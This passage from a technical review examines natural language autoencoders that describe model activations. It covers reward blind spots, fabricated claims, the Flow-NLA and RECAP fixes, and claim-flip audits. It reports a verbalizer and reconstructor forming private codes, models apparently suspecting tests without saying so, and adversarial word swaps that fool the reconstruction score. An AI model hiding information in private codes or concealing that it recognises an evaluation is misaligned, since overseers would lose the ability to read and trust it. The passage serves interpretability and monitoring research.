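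The same training that added unsupported claims to the descriptions also added specific information useful for telling similar texts apart. Lek and colleagues tested this with pairs such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They measured how much higher the judge's log-probability for the right answer was with the right description than with the description of the other text. This gap roughly doubled within a few hundred updates, from 0.6–1.1 to 1.2–2.4.

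It isn't clear why the false-claim rate rose here but stayed flat in Anthropic's experiments. The models were much smaller, and the two groups used different judges and different ways of counting claims.

### What squared error cannot reward

Lek and colleagues also prove that the reward has a blind spot. Training scales activations to length 1. If the reconstructor guesses u, also of length 1, then for an activation H

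‖H − u‖² = 2 − 2 H·u

Many activations may fit the same description z. Let μ(z) be their mean. Averaging over them gives 2 − 2 μ(z)·u, which is smallest when u points in the same direction as the mean:

lowest expected loss = 2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

The description therefore affects the best possible loss only through the mean of the activations that fit it. Adding information that leaves this *conditional mean* unchanged does not lower the loss, even with a perfect reconstructor.

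In their example, an activation points east, west, north or south with equal probability. A description that leaves two outcomes, east and west, rules out half of the possibilities. But the two outcomes cancel, so the mean stays at zero. The table adds a description that leaves east and north, for comparison:

| Remaining possibilities | Mean | Lowest expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| All four directions | (0, 0) | 2 |
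| East or west | (0, 0) | 2 |
| East or north | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.59 |
| East | (1, 0) | 0 |

"East or west" and "east or north" are equally informative, since each halves the possibilities. Only the second earns any reward.

This explains how training can neglect true and useful information, but not why false claims increase. Lek and colleagues don't prove that one causes the other. Their evidence for a causal link comes from an experiment with a different reward.

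### Flow-NLA

Their alternative, *Flow-NLA*, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and the reconstructor must estimate the noise. Suppose the true direction is east and the noisy copy lies midway between east and north. Without a description, the best estimate of the true direction is a compromise between the two. Given the description "east or west", the reconstructor can rule out north, so its estimate moves toward east and its error falls.

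The reward adds up these errors over many noise levels, from almost pure noise to an almost clean copy. Apart from a term that is the same for every description, it approximates a lower bound on log p(h | z), the probability form of the round-trip reward. In the four-direction example, the reward for "east or west" is now about log 2 (one bit) higher than the reward for an empty description.

| Model | Reward | Unsupported claims | Writing defects per description | Classification accuracy |
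|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Squared error | 83.7% | 1.63 | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 0.99 | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Squared error | 77.8% | 1.38 | 84.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 0.89 | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Squared error | 81.3% | 1.50 | 77.5% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 0.75 | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA reduced unsupported claims by 9 to 17 points with almost no change in classification accuracy. On a separate test of predicting the model's behavior, it did slightly worse for two of the three models. Most claims were still unsupported. Their share stayed near or below its level after the warm start, so the main benefit was to keep training from raising it. Lek and colleagues caution that other differences between the runs may account for some of the gap. The new reward also doesn't compare claims with the source text, so a false claim can still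 increase the reward if it makes the activation easier to predict.

### Flipping one claim at a time

Dingeto's audit tests whether reconstruction depends on a particular claim. An editing model changes one claim to a false alternative, or one false claim to another, and leaves the rest of the description alone. The reconstructor then reads both versions:

dependence on the claim = score of the original − score of the edited version

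The released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet flipping a claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. The true figure is probably higher, because the method isn't very sensitive. In a control using a topic the activation was sure to contain, reconstruction identified that topic only 28% of the time.

An informal experiment posted on an AI safety forum seems to contradict this. Replacing all the names, numbers and quotations in a description lowered the FVE by 0.22 on average, while replacing topics and style lowered it by only 0.07. Both results could be right. If a description names three things from the same field, changing one leaves two that still identify the field, but changing all three can lead the reconstructor to a different field. Deletion tests on documents have the same weakness when two passages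 contain the same fact.

Dingeto also built a setting in which every fact is known. Small models read simple stories made from templates, and NLAs described their activations partway through. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. She later juggles and finds a bead. The description scored 0.94:

| Word in the description | True word | Drop in score when flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
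| Market | Forest | 0.10 |
| Mirror | Compass | 0.11 |
| Paint | Juggle | 0.14 |
| Shell | Bead | 0.00 |

Three of the false words improve the reconstruction, while the only true one hardly affects it. "Paint" is the strangest because the activation comes from before the juggling, so it can't contain any information about it. The verbalizer and reconstructor were using the word as part of a private code.

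Such codes appeared in all five ordinary training runs. With an independent reconstructor, the share of coded words that affected the score fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. This is much clearer evidence for codes than anyone has found in a full-size NLA, though the models and their vocabulary were tiny.

As a remedy, Dingeto tried two ways of rewarding the Qwen NLA for claims that reconstruction depends on, one of them using GRPO. The new reward went up, but the claim-by-claim audit showed no improvement. The verbalizer had learned to merge and rearrange its sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted. Choosing the most truthful of five descriptions lowered the share of false claims only from 74.7% to 68.8%.

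### Training the source to be readable

Part of the problem may be that the activation doesn't contain the details. Dingeto trained simple classifiers, or *probes*, to read activations directly, and the probes recovered specific facts only about a third as accurately as the general meaning. If the details are missing, a verbalizer that always writes specifics has to make some of them up.

Dingeto's repair, *RECAP*, changes the model under study instead of the NLA. During training, the model learns to keep chosen facts easy for small linear predictors to recover from its activations. In the story setting, new NLAs then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared.

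The gains were smaller in Pythia-160M, a real but very small language model, where the share of stated words that were true rose from 6% to 44%. A probe was more reliable than the descriptions, separating true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 without RECAP.

Dingeto also tested the probe against deliberate cheating by replacing true words with false ones picked to keep the reconstruction score as high as possible. This removed about 87% of the penalty that a random false word would incur. The probe still scored 0.952 with RECAP but fell to chance without it. But RECAP protects only the chosen facts, and most of that protection fades within a few hundred steps if later training omits the predictors.

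### False starting points and an added fact check

Two further experiments, reported in forum posts, bear directly on what reconstruction selects for. They are small and informal, and each used a single model, so they deserve less weight than the papers.

The first varied the summaries in the warm start for Qwen2.5-7B. In one version, every summary ended with a call to destroy Carthage. Reinforcement learning removed that sentence from all descriptions in fewer than 100 steps. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor.

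In another version, the researchers had Claude write deliberately false summaries. Training hardly corrected them, and by the end a judge accepted only 0.7% of the claims, compared with 7.6% for an NLA with a normal warm start. Yet the two had nearly the same FVE (0.68 and 0.70). Training on the reward therefore quickly eliminated useless text but left false text that varied with the source. In the normal NLA, the share of acceptable claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during training, consistent with the trend Lek and colleagues found.

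The second experiment added a fact check to the reward for a 27-billion-parameter model. The check measured the fraction of names, numbers and similar details in a description that also appeared in the source text. Over 800 further training steps, that fraction rose from 12% to 42%, and the FVE barely changed, from 0.413 to 0.419. A panel of judge models preferred the new descriptions 84% of the time.

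This is encouraging because it suggests that truer descriptions needn't be worse for reconstruction. But the check is for exact matches, so the verbalizer could pass it by listing names from the source without getting anything right about them. The check also requires the source text, which is available for training but doesn't record what the model was computing.

### Identifying a state and explaining it

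Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that even a perfect reconstruction score would be the wrong kind of evidence. Their argument is philosophical and includes no new experiments. They divide a description into a part that identifies the internal state and a part that explains what the state does. For example, a description might connect a state with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", then add that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for reconstruction. If so, replacing the second with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would not lower the score.

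Interventions can test the second part. When researchers asked a Claude model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they found an internal feature for Texas. They replaced it with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the feature had played no role in the answer, replacing it would not have changed the answer. Reconstruction can't test this because it doesn't measure what the model does next.

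The claim-flip results support Šekrst and Geld's general point, but the separation they draw is too clean for real descriptions. In the rabbit experiment, changing the description of a plan changed both the reconstruction and the model's behavior. Šekrst and Geld reply that this shows the words picked out a state with some causal role, which is a weaker conclusion than that the state was a plan.

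The same disagreement affects the most important use of NLAs so far, detecting when a model suspects a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test. More realistic prompts generally lowered the rate, as expected if the descriptions were right. Šekrst and Geld object that the rate would also fall if the model's internal state merely registered that a prompt looked artificial.

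Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to treat descriptions as hypotheses to check by other methods, not as claims proven by reconstruction. They also recommend looking for recurring themes and giving more weight to claims that appear at several tokens. They followed this advice in their own case studies. When Opus 4.6 ignored a faulty calculator's answer of 492 and reported 491, the descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand. A separate method for tracing the model's computation confirmed this.

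That reply is reasonable where another method exists. Šekrst and Geld point out that it is weakest for hidden goals and strategic deception, where there is no known truth about a production model to compare with. They propose reporting the two parts of a description separately and labeling explanations as hypotheses until they pass an intervention test.

Detecting what a model doesn't put into words is now a priority at Anthropic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained in December that the company's interpretability team had shifted toward work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes their written reasoning less useful for monitoring. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor activations directly.

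### What carries over to cited text

The figures for false claims shouldn't carry over to cited text, because claims play a different role in the two round trips. In an NLA, one model writes the claims and the other reconstructs the activation from them, so a wrong name can persist if it still leads to roughly the right activation. With cited text, the reconstructor tries to recover the claim itself from a passage that the model under training didn't write. A wrong date therefore lowers the reward directly, although averaging over a long sentence can make the penalty much smaller.

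A cited passage is also a better source than an activation. An activation may not contain the details that a verbalizer writes about, but a passage usually contains the relevant names and dates, so a model that reads it can use them instead of inventing them.

NLAs more closely resemble methods in which the model writes the text that the reconstructor reads. One such method, REFACT, rewards a model for restating facts that lead to the right answer, and this reward too can fail to penalize a false detail. REFACT's separate reward for matching the annotated evidence should help prevent this, and the NLA results are a reason to keep such a check.

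The conditional-mean argument should also apply to the cosine similarity reward in Cycle-Consistent Search, since for vectors of length 1 a higher cosine means a smaller squared distance. The best expected reward for a search record then depends only on the mean of the embeddings of the questions that fit it. This is an inference, and it may matter little in practice, because plausible questions about the same search results rarely point in opposite directions. The argument doesn't apply to rewards based on log p(claim | evidence), which depend on the whole probability distribution.

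More generally, a good average reconstruction score is weak evidence that any individual claim is true. Claims about activations are hard to check, but anyone can compare a cited claim with its source passage, and a checker can do the same during training. The forum experiment with the added fact check suggests that a round-trip reward and a direct check can work together, though only a test on cited text could confirm this for citations.

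Claim flipping could also become part of a reward for citations. Suppose the claim is that keepers first lit the Carrow Point lamp in 1874. A program changes the year to 1784, and the reconstructor scores both versions with the cited passage:

reward = log p(claim | passage) − log p(flipped claim | passage)

Given passage A, the reconstructor might assign "1874" a probability of 0.9 and "1784" a probability of 0.001, for a reward of about log 900, or 6.8. Given the passage about summer visitors, it might assign both years a probability of 0.002, for a reward of zero. The rest of the sentence is the same in both versions, so most of its contribution to the reward cancels, which should reduce the advantage of copying the passage's wording.

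Nobody appears to have trained a model this way. The reward would still need a baseline for dates that the reconstructor can already produce unaided, as well as accurate edits. In Dingeto's audit, one editing model changed only the intended claim 68% of the time, and its oversized edits made reconstruction seem about seven times as dependent on individual claims as it was. A more precise editor changed only the intended claim 99% of the time.
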